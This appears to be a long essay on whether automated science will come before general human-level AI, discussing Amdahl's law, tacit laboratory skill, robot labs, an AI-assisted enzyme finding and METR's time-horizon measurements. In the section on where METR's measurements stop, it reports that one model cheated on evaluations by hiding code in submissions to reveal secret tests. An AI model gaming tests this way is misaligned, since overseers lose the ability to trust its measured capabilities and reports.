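The other argument requires automating only AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* describes future systems that could handle the whole cycle of AI development, from formulating research questions to testing and refining new models. If such a system couldn't read X-rays, it could collect X-rays, train a model to read them, and then do the same for each remaining task it couldn't do. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, calls research and development "a bunch of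 tasks to automate" and equates the automated development of new AI services with general intelligence.

Turning every task into a problem in AI research counts as a reduction only if the conversion is quick. Representing exams as dots in a graph, for example, doesn't help if it takes longer than scheduling them by hand. Building an AI system takes time, computing power and data, and some of the data may not exist yet. A machine that had invented the perfect way to train a household robot would still need robots, and records of them succeeding and failing at housework.

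The ability to build general AI could therefore arrive before general AI itself. In EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), Drexler distinguishes the intelligence of a child, who can learn, from that of an expert, who can already perform. An automated AI researcher would be an expert in AI research, but it would still have to learn every other field.

A looser definition of general intelligence can hide this difference. Drexler's later update, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, proposes that general intelligence is a property of flexible systems of services, which can include AI research. A company with an automated AI researcher and a catalogue of specialised products might already meet that definition, but it would not match people across the whole range of work until products existed for the rest of that work.

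An AI that can do AI research could still take a long time to build one that can do every task. Human researchers have been trying for about seventy years and haven't succeeded. An automated researcher that only equalled them would have the same work left to do, though it might work much faster. The AI 2027 forecasters estimated that getting from an AI vastly better than people at AI research to one much better at *every* mental task would take 95 years of work at a human pace, including the work of extending its abilities beyond AI research. They also expected AI to do this work hundreds of times faster, but tasks whose results are hard to check could slow even a fully automated developer, as *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out.

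A better reason to link the two milestones is Ryan's view that an AI able to replace the best AI researchers would probably have to compete with the best human experts at nearly everything (except vision), including learning from few examples. One of the AI 2027 forecasters added that skill at long and varied projects should transfer to other work. If they are right, an automated AI researcher would already be close to general AI. But this is a prediction about which abilities will arrive together, and Ryan softened it from "has to" to "probably". It would be wrong if Karnofsky's collection of specialised systems could do the research between them.

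### Chess and translation

People have been wrong before about which tasks need general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He expected that any programs able to do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and that one of them might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a task and see it whole, and that a program with this ability would not stay confined to chess.

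IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of moves. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written before that defeat, Davis observed that the program worked on "the narrowest possible principles" and could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" Hofstadter had by then concluded that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as a plane flies without flapping its wings.

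Machine translation is a later example. AI researchers used to consider it AI-complete because a translator sometimes has to understand the scene a sentence describes. To translate "the vase fell on the table and it broke" into French, a translator must decide which object broke, because "vase" is masculine and "table" is feminine. Language models now translate well, although they still lack many human abilities. The economists Jones and Tonetti give AlphaFold as an example of a specialised model that automates part of scientific research.

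These cases are a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that science needs general intelligence. They don't settle the question, partly because failed predictions are easier to remember than tasks that remain unsolved. The translation example also gives some support to the opposite view, because the models that translate so well can write code and discuss medicine too, which makes them far more general than Deep Blue.

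Hofstadter could have been right about science even if he was wrong about chess. Davis thought he was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won his earlier match against Deep Blue by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Deep Blue could manage without this ability because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. A scientist with a strange result has no list of legal moves to search, and has to ask whether the theory, the instrument or the question is at fault.

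A more direct test is to build a machine that does research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the "AI Scientist", a system meant to automate the whole process from conception to publication. It can complete every step, according to the University of British Columbia's announcement, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). But it works only in computer science, and it sometimes produces underdeveloped ideas or inaccurate citations. A machine evidently doesn't need general human-level intelligence to go through all the steps of research, though it may need it to do them well enough to make researchers unnecessary.

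### Why 99 percent is not all

Specialised systems might do nearly all of science and leave people a small remainder that does need general intelligence. By Amdahl's law, if machines do a share *p* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by at most

1 / (1 − *p*).

| Share automated | Greatest speed-up | Human work left in a 100-day project |
|---|---|---|
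| 5% | 1.05 times | 95 days |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 70 days |
| 50% | 2 times | 50 days |
| 90% | 10 times | 10 days |
| 99% | 100 times | 1 day |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | a tenth of a day |

The low rows are realistic for some fields. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman considers a biomedical project in which reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 percent of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 percent. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that AI could address only 30 percent of what slows commercial aviation, because engineers would still have to build prototypes, test them and convince regulators. For AI research, Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* found that agents able to pass the proposed tests might automate half of researchers' hours, which would at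 most double the pace.

In the higher rows, each further factor of ten requires machines to take over nine tenths of the work people still do. That gets harder if the easy tasks were automated first. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a project as many small decisions, a fraction of which are novel, meaning that nothing the AI has learned covers them. If 1 percent are novel, people must make ten decisions in a project with 1,000 and a thousand in a project with 100,000. Human effort keeps growing in proportion to the work unless the novel fraction falls to zero.

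The formula assumes that every project still needs the same work, that the steps happen one after another, and that the human part takes as long as before. A laboratory can change all three by reorganising. A chemist who used to spend a week choosing among a hundred compounds can skip the choice if a robot can make them all. Better choices can also save work. The AI 2027 forecasters argued that if running experiments took half of researchers' time, an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double progress even if the experiments ran no faster. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* replies that choosing well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire long after it can run experiments.

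Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It saved time by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. If a fraction *p* of research is automated and changes like these make the rest *r* times faster, the limit on the overall speedup rises from 1/(1 − *p*) to *r*/(1 − *p*). With 90 percent automated and the rest twice as fast, research could go up to 20 times faster instead of ten.

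Reorganising can raise the limit a great deal without making the people unnecessary. Ryan pointed out that AIs no better than people at the last 1 percent, but thirty times faster, would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. But those AIs would have to be able to do the last 1 percent, which specialised systems might be unable to do.

### Where specialised systems could be enough

In *Can AI Solve Science*, Wolfram divides scientific work into predicting what will happen, explaining it, and discovering things that have particular properties or are "interesting". Specialised systems are best suited to prediction and to searches for a stated property, because a computer or an instrument can check whether they succeeded. They could plausibly take over protein shape prediction, much of the search for new materials, and narrow areas of genetics. One laboratory robot has already formed and tested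 hypotheses about yeast genes, though it could do little else.

Mathematics is a less certain case. A specialised system with a proof checker could produce theorems forever, but most would be worthless, and choosing the interesting ones requires some sense of what mathematicians care about. A system might learn this without general intelligence, since it concerns a single field with a large written record.

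Specialised systems probably could not automate anthropology, history or most of psychology, where researchers need a broad understanding of people to interpret what they observe. The same is true of much of medicine, where a doctor running a trial may have to combine genetics and statistics with a guess about why patients have stopped taking their pills.

Whether automating AI research requires general intelligence may depend on what the research is meant to achieve. A fairly specialised system might learn to improve language models on tests that a computer can score. But an automated researcher trying to build the abilities AI still lacks would also have to recognise good nursing, good jokes and good diplomacy, or find people who could. A system is less likely to be narrow the more kinds of AI it can build.

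## Physical experiments and laboratory skill

AI research needs only computers, but testing a better antibiotic proposed by an AI system requires someone to grow bacteria, add the drug and count the survivors. AI companies could therefore automate their own research while biology, chemistry and materials science still depended on people to run experiments.

An AI system needs a robot or a person to carry out a physical experiment. It also needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't fully write down, such as why a procedure that worked last week failed today. Experiments also take time, because cells grow and patients recover at their own pace.

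The time experiments take has less effect than it seems to on whether automated science arrives before or after general human-level AI. Human scientists also have to wait for cells to grow, and a machine that ran a ten-year study without human researchers would still have automated that study. Slow experiments mainly limit how fast automated science can go, while a lack of hands or tacit knowledge could prevent it altogether.

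### What written instructions leave out

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Polanyi thought science depends on skills like this, which apprentices learn by working beside a master.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed researchers at several British laboratories who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced. He found that no team had got a laser working from written instructions alone. Every team that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

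Some builders got their lasers to work partly because they happened to mount a heavy component in a way that kept one wire short. They didn't yet know that the wire's length mattered, so they had no reason to mention it in an article.

Machines might learn this kind of unnoticed detail quite easily. Given photographs of fifty attempts, a system could compare the lasers that worked with those that didn't and identify the wire as a possible cause. Skills of the hand and eye take many more examples to learn. A biologist who can tell at a glance through the microscope that her cells are unhealthy has learned to do so by looking at cells thousands of times, and a machine would need thousands of labelled images or practice of its own.

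Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, accepts that language models lack tacit knowledge. It suggests that scientists can pass some of it on through "skills", which are often text files that tell an AI agent how to do a task. But a text file can contain only what somebody has put into words, and the laser builders could not have written one that mentioned the wire. The essay also suggests giving agents old laboratory notebooks, which might help more if they record failures.

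Computational work requires tacit knowledge, as laboratory work does. Google DeepMind gives the example of getting a simulation to run well, and AI researchers have a similar knack for training runs. But an agent can try a thousand settings on a small model in a day, while a thousand attempts to keep a delicate cell line alive would take years. This difference in practice time is a better reason to expect AI research to be automated before biology than the idea that only biologists rely on tacit knowledge.

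### Novices with an AI adviser

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on whether AI can supply laboratory skill, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They were concerned that AI might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, so they tested how well beginners could do the same kinds of work with a harmless one. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants were taught only safety and how to use language models. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

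The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent), and a difference of one person means very little. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced their chances or more than doubled them.

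The results for single tasks are more informative about tacit skill. Growing cells requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which students usually learn from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard. But 55 percent of those without AI succeeded, as did 69 percent of those with AI, who succeeded about six days sooner. Evidently, people can learn some of what mentors teach without having one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe.

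Assembling DNA went much worse, partly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. These are mistakes of reasoning and knowledge rather than manual skill, and better models may avoid them. The low completion rate is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that tacit skill is a lasting barrier.

The models were also old by late 2026, and the participants may not have made full use of them. Two in five people with AI never uploaded an image. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when an answer was wrong or work out what to ask next, whereas trained researchers can. An AI in charge of an experiment would have to work out the questions itself, which the trial did not test.

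### Robots at the bench

Robots can replace human hands if the procedure is regular enough. The best-known early attempt was the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which a team led by Gerbrand Ceder described in *Nature* in 2023. People gave it 58 inorganic compounds to make, all of them stable according to calculations. Its software chose which powders to combine and how hot to bake them, based on recipes from the scientific literature. Robotic arms mixed the powders, moved them in and out of furnaces and took X-ray patterns of the products. The software compared each pattern with the one expected for the target compound, and revised the recipe if the compound had not formed. The team reported that the laboratory made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days.

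Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had fitted many patterns badly. They argued that in most cases the robots had probably made a known compound, in which two kinds of atom are mixed at random, rather than the predicted new compound, in which each kind has its own place. Ceder's team maintained that the laboratory had shown that robots could make predicted compounds, but acknowledged that a person could have analysed the patterns better.

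The robots completed their share of the work, but if the critics are right, the results were interpreted incorrectly. Running a laboratory day and night only produces mistakes faster if its results are misinterpreted.

In a project reported in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks avoided this problem by choosing a goal that an instrument could measure. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells, in a mixture containing the machinery that cells use to make proteins. GPT-5 proposed batches of mixtures, Ginkgo's robots prepared them and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost was about 40 percent below the previous best. People chose the goal, and they still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures. The team also showed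 the saving for only one protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

This is real experimental work that would be tedious to do by hand, but it is close to the easiest case for a robot because all 36,000 experiments were the same experiment with different ingredients. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that biology also needs a robot that can do the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" a good student does almost instinctively, and that robotics isn't close to this (Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Similar weaknesses keep robots out of most housework. Although Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories, it concedes that they suit only some fields, are expensive and are at an early stage.

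### The enzyme system

Anthropic set up its own biology laboratory in the spring of 2026. That September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced an early result, achieved "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

About 950 copies of Claude searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours, looking for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 candidate genes and narrowed these down to about 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that the DNA beside one of the genes contained regularly spaced repeats, somewhat like CRISPR, and reported this to the scientists. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, in The Indian Express, reports that the enzyme this gene encodes was already known. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats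 and an accompanying protein.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why noticing the repeats was useful. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features specified in advance, so it misses anything unexpected. A human expert might spot an oddity but can't read billions of sequences.

People did all the bench work. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the scientists first found, in another team's data from 2022, that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found small RNAs there too. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or that anyone could use the system to edit genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real shift in the agents' freedom to judge what was interesting, but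 told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, questioned how independent the discovery was. His team had studied the system for years without publishing and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He says the two findings involve the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar proteins. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports that he had discussed unpublished work with Claude and given it access to project files and messages.

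Mestre does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took the work, and says he can't show that it did. He told CNN that information from his team might have reached the model through training. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He told the Anadolu news agency, in remarks that Sabah published, that Claude received a narrow biological question and a dataset experts had already prepared.

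Either explanation would weaken the claim. If the model had learned of the system from Mestre's files, it repeated a human discovery. If experts had narrowed the search to a promising area, people had made one of the choices that automated science would have to make. Yoon and colleagues report that the agent's records show it recognising the repeats by looking directly at the DNA. This is some evidence against simple recall, although it comes from the company and doesn't settle how much the experts' preparation contributed.

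The episode is better evidence that laboratory work limits automated science. Claude's search took less than a day, but the experiments needed to work out what the system does have barely begun. Anthropic's chief executive has not ruled out eventually letting Claude operate the equipment, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, but for now human scientists carry out every experiment.

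### An AI that directs technicians

The simplest reply is that an AI could tell people which experiments to run, as Amodei's virtual biologist would. Human scientists have long worked this way. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, had assistants build and work his air pump, and historians still call the experiments his. By this convention, an AI that directed technicians would be doing science. But the historian Steven Shapin has argued that Boyle's technicians contributed a great deal of skill and judgment for which they got no credit, which is a reason to distrust the convention.

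A project by Rodriques's laboratory, FutureHouse, came fairly close to this arrangement in 2025. People entered the name of an eye disease that causes blindness into its system, Robin. Robin searched the literature, suggested a treatment strategy and picked drugs to test on cells. Human scientists did the tests. Robin then analysed the data, proposed a follow-up experiment and picked a second set of drugs. One of these, which doctors already use for glaucoma, worked well in the cells. Because the people doing the lab work were trained scientists, it's hard to know how much they fixed along the way.

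A laboratory could test whether an AI is doing the research by replacing the people who carry out its instructions. The AI would be doing the research if technicians who knew standard methods, but nothing about the project, got equally good results at several sites. Anyone whose experience was needed to get those results would still be a researcher. The British laser builders would have failed this test because their results depended on whom they had talked to.

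An AI could pass without having all of the technicians' skills. It can rely on them to keep a pipette steady, because its plan doesn't depend on how they do it, but it does need to find out why an experiment failed. It could watch through cameras, ask what the cells looked like, and have two technicians repeat the step in different ways. The head of a large laboratory works in roughly this way, but usually after years at the bench, and nobody has shown that an AI can do without that experience across a range of experiments.

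Hong and colleagues' trial counts against the version of the technician argument in which anyone willing to follow instructions could carry out an AI's experiments. It doesn't refute the argument itself, since the participants were novices who had to direct themselves.

Whether automated science arrives before general human-level AI can depend on whether the definition of automated science allows human technicians to run the experiments. If it does, experimental science could be automated long before robots are dexterous, and therefore before AI matches people at every task, including physical ones. Under the RAND review's definition, machines must also run the experiments, so much of experimental science can't be automated until robots improve, which narrows the gap between the two events.

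Research that relied on technicians might be slow, because they work at human speed and take years to train. An AI with a million ideas to test would soon run out of technicians.

### Testing fewer ideas

Google DeepMind argues that AI is making ideas easier to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive. AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving better algorithms, can search through huge numbers of candidates unattended, but if it suggests a promising catalyst, a chemist still has to make and measure it. Mathematics and computer science are the main exceptions, because computers can check the results. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems, and the company's Aletheia system solved six within the week allowed. Even in mathematics, one of the company's researchers expects "proof indigestion", as AI produces results faster than people can review them.

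The company sells AI tools to scientists, so it has an interest in presenting the shortage of testing, rather than the quality of the ideas, as the problem. But the two are connected, because better ideas produce more successes from the same number of tests. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and five of them work. If an AI supplies 10,000 more ideas of the same quality, the number of successes will not rise, because the laboratory can still test only 100. An AI that picks better ideas will help, but it can raise the number of successes to 100 at most. If a share *p* of tested ideas now succeed, better choices can multiply successes by no more than 1/*p*. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, so even perfect foresight would raise the number of approvals per drug tested only about tenfold.

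That is still a large gain, and there are early signs of better choices. Gary Peltz, a scientist at Stanford, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two from his own reading and experience, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a system that generates and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped and two of Co-Scientist's did. But the sample is tiny, and Google DeepMind selected the example. If two of the five drugs were certain to work and the five were split between the lists at random, both would be on Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time.

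Choosing well can save time as well as money. Suppose a project needs *k* rounds of experiments, one after another, and each round takes *e* weeks at the bench and *d* weeks of analysis and planning. The project takes

*k* × (*e* + *d*)

weeks. With ten rounds, four weeks for cells to grow and two weeks of thinking, that is 60 weeks. An AI that thinks instantly cuts it to 40. If the AI also learns enough from each round to need only five, the project takes 20. Robots can sometimes reduce the number of rounds further by testing every option at once. But no amount of intelligence gets the project below four weeks unless the AI can speed up the cells or do without them.

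Simulation is the way to avoid physical experiments. AlphaFold can often spare a biologist the months of work it takes to measure a protein's shape, and a simulator that predicted drug effects as accurately as AlphaFold predicts protein shapes would remove most of the need for manual work, tacit knowledge and waiting. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and few other parts of biology have comparable data. Mike Connell of the scientific software company Enthought says in Buntz (2024), *AI agents*, that chemistry and biology lack enough data to map what is possible. His remark is nearly two years old, but better models alone don't fill this gap, because somebody has to make the measurements.

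A simulator is also least reliable where a discovery would be most surprising, because it has no data on anything similar. The A-Lab's list came from calculations that treated each compound as perfectly ordered, and the critics' main complaint was that real materials often aren't. Scientists could learn this only by making the materials. Simulation will probably greatly reduce the experimental work in some fields, starting with those that already have large, uniform sets of measurements. It can do much less for a new drug, because nobody has yet recorded its effects on patients over five years.

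## Long projects and learning on the job

Research projects often last months or years, and the people who run them need two abilities that short tests of AI don't measure. First, they have to keep track of the goal, what they tried and why it failed. In the fourth year of a five-year drug study, for example, someone still has to know why the team rejected a higher dose in the first year. Second, they have to learn from the work itself, so that by the end they know the project better than anyone could have at the start.

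Short tests can make AI look more capable than it is. *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared 61 machine-learning experts with 2024 AI agents on seven research tasks. When both had two hours, the agents did better than the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time, and with enough of it they overtook the agents.

Ordinary jobs need these abilities too. An office manager remembers which supplier let her down last winter, and a new paralegal learns over months how each lawyer likes a contract drafted. The order of automation therefore depends partly on whether science or ordinary jobs need these abilities more.

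### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measure of whether AI can do long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task.
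2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR counts work as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, while a week spent debugging a complicated program counts as a long task, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

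*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones between the two measurements, but the growth is far too large for those changes to explain.

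The 80 percent horizons are much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Mythos Preview's was about four hours, according to the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at 16 hours and 80 percent of the time at four, METR's type of curve gives its chance of success on a task of *t* hours as

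1 / (1 + *t*/16).

For a work month of 160 hours, that is about 9 percent. METR's results suggest that running the agent many times would often fail to make up for this. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where more attempts help.

### Where the measurements stop

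METR considers its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In some tasks, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. The model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

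| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The lowest value is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. The lowest could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, while the highest includes credit for work the model didn't do. METR considers none of the three values robust. It instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

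METR has since put more weight on other tests. In September, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model on a budget and a test of conceptual reasoning. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a broader set of tests. The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is a large part of METR's research, so asking models to do it is a more realistic test of automated research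 than most.

### Thirteen months to a month of work

People often extend METR's trend to predict when AI will be able to do projects that last months. If the horizon is now *H* hours and doubles every *d* months, it will reach *L* hours after

*d* × log₂(*L*/*H*)

months. Going from 16 hours to 160 takes about 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at four months each. Changing the success rate or the doubling time moves the date by up to two years. Counting from May 2026, the horizon would reach a work month in:

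| Doubling time | 50 percent success | 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Seven months | April 2028 | June 2029 |

None of these dates is a good forecast of automated research.

Even the starting point is uncertain, because METR's figures for how long tasks take humans come from a small number of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in those figures could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At four months per doubling, that moves the date by about five months either way. The doubling time was much more reliable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

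The trend might not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable fraction of companies' computing power. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by a METR researcher, expects growth to speed up when AI does much of AI research, and advises against extending the trend far beyond one month.

A month on METR's scale also represents less work than it sounds, because METR times people who have never seen the project before. A METR researcher compares a one-month task to a new employee's first project. An expert who already knows the project might do the same work in as little as a tenth of the time. At that speed, matching a month of her work would require a horizon of 1,600 hours, which would take another 13 months to reach.

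A long time horizon on METR's tasks would not be enough to automate science, mainly because those tasks come with a goal and a way to score the result. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. An AI with a 160-hour horizon could often complete a carefully specified month-long assignment, but to automate science it would also have to work out what the assignment should be and notice when it needs to change.

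### Fifteen minutes at OpenAI

AI agents do much worse on real research tasks than on METR's test. In September 2026, OpenAI published a chart of how often its agents succeeded at tasks its researchers had given them, grouped by how long a person would need. Naam concluded from the chart that the 80 percent horizon without human help had stayed near 15 minutes. In November, with newer data, he put it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at nine minutes at Google. Mythos Preview's horizon of four hours on METR's test is 15 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes. Naam thinks METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do now.

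Both measurements could be right. If an expert who knows the project needs only a tenth as long as METR's newcomers, a four-hour task on METR's scale would take her 24 minutes, which would explain most of the gap. Naam also compares OpenAI's figure with an estimate for newer models that is 33 times longer, and a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three unexplained. METR's tasks are also more clearly specified. A researcher who asks an agent to "fix the data loader" may leave out much of what she wants, and there may be no test for whether the work is finished.

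The choice of an 80 percent success rate matters as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November update, estimates that between March and October unaided success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to those two points in each month gives roughly these horizons:

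| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable at short ones. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points and the 80 percent values lie well outside their range, so the close match with Naam's figure may be partly luck.

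Naam's evidence that agents are unreliable at real research is stronger than his evidence that they are improving slowly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now give agents harder two-hour tasks than they did in the spring, the success rates understate the improvement. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded at each task, and left out the uncertain cases.

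An agent that succeeds half the time at two-hour tasks may be very valuable to a company that wants AI to help its researchers, because they can discard the failures. A company that wants to do without researchers needs agents that are far more dependable or that can recognise their own failures.

### Starting each task from the same state

Agents may do worse at real work partly because they never become familiar with it. A language model's internal numbers stop changing after training, so it starts each task from the same state. It loses anything it worked out in earlier tasks unless someone includes it in the text the model reads, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. Continual learning would let a model keep and build on what it learned during the work. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* lists continual learning and the ability to handle truly long tasks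 as things automated research will need in addition to coding ability.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that the lack of continual learning was the main obstacle to using AI for ordinary work. He had spent many hours trying to use language models to help produce his podcast, for example by rewriting transcripts. The models did a passable job, but he couldn't coach them to improve as he would an employee. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, a method by which nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became.

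Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar point when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. He said agents couldn't yet do an intern's job, partly because they don't remember what people tell them, and he expected fixing this and their other weaknesses to take about a decade. Both men were describing the models of 2025. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists Patel among the people who moved towards shorter timelines in late 2026.

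The usual reply is that a machine doesn't have to learn the way people do if it has good enough substitutes. The simplest substitute is keeping notes. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so the agent writes a summary before the context fills up and reads it when it starts again. But summaries of summaries lose information quickly. If each one keeps 90 percent of the facts in the previous one, only about 12 percent are left after twenty. An agent can avoid this by keeping a full log, but then it has to notice that an entry from March is relevant to a problem in September.

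A longer context delays the problem. A million tokens, the word fragments that models process, come to about 750,000 words of English, which would take a person around 50 hours to read. That could hold the history of a small project, but not a year of code, measurements and failed experiments. Dividing the work among a team of agents also helps, because each agent needs to remember only its own part. Teams work best on projects that are easy to split, but these are not long tasks by METR's definition.

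Companies can also train the next model on records of the last one's work. This is a slow kind of continual learning, since it might take months for a lesson to reach the next model. But every copy of that model then has it, whereas a company loses an employee's experience when she leaves.

These substitutes preserve facts better than skills. A note that a supplier is unreliable is about as useful as remembering it, but notes can't capture much tacit knowledge. Limited memory also isn't the only problem. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment might have given up just as early with a perfect record of everything they had tried.

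### A year's programming in eleven days

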